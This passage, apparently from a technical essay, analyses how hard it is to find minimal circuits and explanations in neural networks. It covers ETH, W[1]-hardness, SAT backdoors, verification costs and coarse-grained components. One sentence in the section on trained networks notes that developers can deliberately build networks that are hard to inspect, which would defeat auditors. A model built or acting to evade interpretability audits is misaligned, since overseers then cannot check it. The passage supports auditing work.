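Refuting ETH removes the basis for a set of more precise lower bounds. Under ETH, no algorithm could find a clique of k vertices in a graph with n vertices in time f(k) · n^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k, so trying every set of k vertices was essentially the best possible method. The reduction by Adolfi and colleagues gave a similar bound for circuits. It turns a graph into a network with one neuron per vertex, one per edge and two more, so that a clique of k vertices corresponds to a faithful circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons, or 57 neurons for k = 10. Under ETH, the exponent for finding a circuit of u neurons therefore had to grow at least in proportion to √u. This bound may still be true, but it is no longer proven.

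W[1]-hardness loses a supporting argument in the same way. ETH implied FPT ≠ W[1] because a fast algorithm for Clique would also solve 3-SAT quickly:

1. Divide the m clauses of a formula into k groups.
2. Make one vertex for each way of satisfying a group, which gives at most 7^(m/k) vertices per group.
3. Join two vertices from different groups if they agree on the variables they share.

A clique with one vertex from each group is then a satisfying assignment. If an algorithm could find it in time f(k) · N^c, where N is the number of vertices, the exponent would be about cm/k, and we could make that as small a fraction of m as we liked by using more groups. That would have refuted ETH. ETH has since been refuted, so this consequence no longer counts against a fast algorithm for Clique. But nobody has found such an algorithm, and the refutation of ETH does not provide one.

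The weaker assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], rules out fewer running times. For a W[1]-hard problem, it excludes running times such as 2^k · n³, but not n^√k. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, n^√k is about three billion steps, compared with 10^30 for n^k. So under this assumption, W[1]-hardness gives no reason to think that the obvious search is nearly optimal.

In *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, Siam (2026) proves and uses W[1]-hardness for a problem about the structure of formulas, and also shows how to state a running-time bound without assuming ETH. Siam proves that a substantially faster algorithm for that problem would solve 3-SAT on N variables in 2^o(N/log N) steps, faster than the new algorithms do.

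The events of 2026 also affect how confident anyone should be in P ≠ NP. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow granted that the strong version of ETH was uncertain but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, posted on the same blog in November 2026, reprints an unpublished note written two years earlier. The note compares P ≠ NP with two other conjectures, one about finding three numbers that add up to zero and the other about finding shortest paths between all pairs of points. It supports all three on the grounds that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. AI models have since refuted the other two, so this is now a weaker reason to believe P ≠ NP.

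The note's second reason applies only to P ≠ NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP, while each of the other conjectures had only 15 to 20 problems known to be equivalent to it. The new results don't affect this reason, and none comes close to giving a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

*Open No More* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI's model proved the unique games conjecture in the same month, which makes some hardness claims firmer. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can now guarantee a vertex cover within any constant factor below 2 of the minimum size. The simple method of repeatedly picking an uncovered edge and adding both its endpoints guarantees a factor of 2, so its guarantee is about as good as possible.

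### Whether trained networks are as hard as the worst case

The second premise holds under its conditions, but it concerns the worst network of each size. The pessimist still has to show that trained networks are as hard to explain as those.

A theorem by Adolfi and colleagues excludes polynomial-time algorithms that are correct "in all but a small number of cases". "Small" here means that the number of errors grows only polynomially with the length of the input, as in the underlying result from Lane Hemaspaandra and Ryan Williams. There are about 10^301 inputs of 1,000 bits, and a bound of n³ allows a billion errors among them. An algorithm that failed on one input in a trillion would make about 10^289 errors, so the theorem does not exclude it.

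Limiting a network's depth and the size of its weights is not enough to make the search easy. The networks built from Clique have only four layers, and their weights do not grow with the graph. Adolfi and colleagues also show that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer. If training makes the search easier, it must be because of the patterns of connections it produces, and Adolfi and colleagues say they have not explored the structure of learned weights.

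The difficulty of satisfiability can depend heavily on a formula's structure, so "typical" difficulty depends on where the formulas come from. Solvers often handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables that come from checking hardware and software, yet fail on some much smaller ones. Randomly generated formulas also vary in difficulty. With three variables per clause, almost all are satisfiable if there are far fewer than about 4.3 clauses per variable, and almost none are if there are far more, so one can usually guess the answer from the ratio alone when it is far from 4.3.

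One kind of helpful structure is a strong backdoor, a set of variables such that the rest of the formula becomes easy whichever values we give them. With a backdoor of 20 variables, about a million easy formulas replace the original one, even if it has 100,000 variables. But finding the backdoor can be hard. Siam studies backdoors that leave a forest, meaning that the graph linking variables to the clauses they appear in has no cycles. The algorithm finds a backdoor of size k in time proportional to the formula's length multiplied by 2^(2^O(k)). Even without the hidden constant, that second factor is over four billion for k = 5. If the remaining graph may be slightly more complex than a forest, finding a smallest backdoor is W[1]-hard.

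In a ReLU network, the neurons that could be either active or inactive within a region act as a backdoor, because fixing their states makes the network linear. If there are 15 such neurons, any question about the region can be answered by solving 32,768 (2^15) linear programs, even if the network has thousands of other neurons. With 1,000 such neurons, this method is infeasible. Widening the region increases their number, which helps explain why verifiers do well with tiny changes to an image and badly with large ones.

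The evidence from explanation problems is similarly mixed. Solvers found actual causes in models with thousands of variables, and most of the real fault trees had none of the conflicts that make causes hard to check. But exact verification ran out of time or memory on an image classifier with a few thousand neurons. In trained language models, circuits with a tiny share of the edges can come close to the full model's accuracy, which suggests that good circuits are easier to find than in the worst case. However, the same models contain backup heads, and such redundancy is one reason exact search is difficult.

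Finding a good circuit is also weak evidence about how hard it is to find the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues consider whether faithful circuits are so common that a heuristic would find one by chance. If one subset in 10,000 of a given size were faithful, random sampling would find one after about 10,000 tries on average, but the minimum circuit could still be unique and very hard to find. They prove that counting faithful circuits is #P-complete, so nobody can efficiently confirm in general that they are common.

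The third premise therefore remains open, because no theorem shows that explaining trained networks is either hard or easy on average. Developers can also deliberately build networks that are hard to inspect, so an auditor who can explain ordinary networks may still fail on these.

### When polynomial time is still too slow

Even if trained networks allow polynomial-time methods, many of those methods would still be unusable at the scale of modern models. The table gives the number of checks for a million components. It assumes that an ordinary run of the network takes 10 milliseconds and a verifier check takes 18 seconds. The 18-second figure is the average per neuron when Hadad and colleagues certified circuits in a digit classifier with 34 hidden neurons.

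| Method | Checks | Time at 10 ms | Time at 18 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search for one breaking point | 20 | 0.2 seconds | 6 minutes |
| One greedy pass | 10^6 | 2.8 hours | 208 days |
| Repeated greedy passes, worst case | 5 × 10^11 | 158 years | 285,000 years |
| Delta debugging, worst case | 10^12 | 317 years | 570,000 years |
| Testing every set of three | 1.7 × 10^17 | 53 million years | 95 billion years |

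With 1,000 machines in parallel, 10^12 ordinary runs would take about four months. That might be worthwhile once, for an important question, but not for every prompt a developer wants to understand. The times in the verifier column are also too low, because a check takes far longer on a network with a million components than on one with 34.

Even a linear number of checks can be too many, since each check takes longer on a larger model. CodeLlama-13B has about 110 times as many weights as GPT-2 small and 120 times as many edges. If the time per run grows with the number of weights, testing each edge once takes about 13,000 times as long as on GPT-2 small. ACDC needed 18,783 seconds on GPT-2 small with 200 prompts, so it would take roughly eight years on CodeLlama on the same hardware. Edge Pruning could handle CodeLlama because the number of training steps it needs doesn't depend on the number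 of edges.

The quadratic worst case does not always occur. If the second greedy pass removes nothing, two million checks are enough. If the test is monotone and only 100 of the million components matter, QuickXPlain finds a subset-minimal explanation in fewer than 3,000 checks. The running time of methods like this depends mainly on the size of the explanation, so they are useful when the explanation is small.

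Even a proof that P = NP would not necessarily make minimal explanations practical to find in large networks. An algorithm that takes n^10 steps runs in polynomial time, but it would need 10^30 steps for a network of 1,000 neurons.

### Coarser units and what they hide

Using fewer, larger components makes limited searches practical, but not exhaustive ones. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLP blocks, but only 156 components if each of its 12 MLP blocks and 144 attention heads counts as one unit. These components form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 sets of three. At 10 milliseconds per run, testing every set of three would take under two hours, but an exhaustive search would still have to cover about 10^47 possible circuits.

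Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that treating an MLP block as one unit simplifies the search, but they analyse individual neurons because these better reflect what the network computes. A block can do several things at once. If one of its neurons helps to copy names and another helps to close brackets, the block does matter for names, but an engineer who disables it will also impair the network's ability to close brackets.

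Opposite effects within a block can also cancel. Suppose a block outputs a1 − a2, where both neurons are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The block's output is 0 on both prompts, so patching the whole block changes nothing, and a circuit made of blocks leaves it out. Yet patching a1 alone changes the block's output by 1. An engineer who edits a1 for another purpose could therefore disturb the behaviour being explained, even though the circuit omits this block.

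The smallest explanation measured in blocks may not overlap with the smallest measured in neurons. Suppose block A can produce a behaviour by itself but needs 1,000 of its neurons, while blocks B and C can jointly produce it using only one neuron each. The minimum circuit is A if size is measured in blocks, but the two neurons in B and C if size is measured in neurons.

Coarser variables can also change which events count as causes. If the rock-throwing model had no variables for the two hits, only the pair of throws would be a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. A coarse model of a network can similarly fail to distinguish a main attention head from its backup.

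A compromise is to start with blocks and then test the neurons inside the ones that remain. If a greedy pass over GPT-2 small's 156 units left two MLP blocks and no heads, a second pass over those blocks' 6,144 neurons would bring the total to 6,300 checks, compared with about 37,000 for a single pass over every neuron and head. With a monotone test, the result is still subset-minimal at the level of neurons, because the second pass tests every remaining neuron. It may be much larger than the minimum, as it would be if the first pass had kept block A. An ordinary patching test is not monotone, so the result can fail to be even subset-minimal.

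The same approach can shorten the search for joint errors in an agent's log. In the booking example, the agent made mistakes at steps 10 and 30 of 50. If developers divide the log into five phases of ten steps, they can test the 5 single phases and 10 pairs of phases, and find that correcting the first and third together saves the booking. They can then test each step in the first phase with each step in the third, which takes another 100 tests, for a total of 115 instead of the 1,225 needed to try every pair of steps. But they need a correct version of each whole phase, which may be harder to write than a correction for one step.
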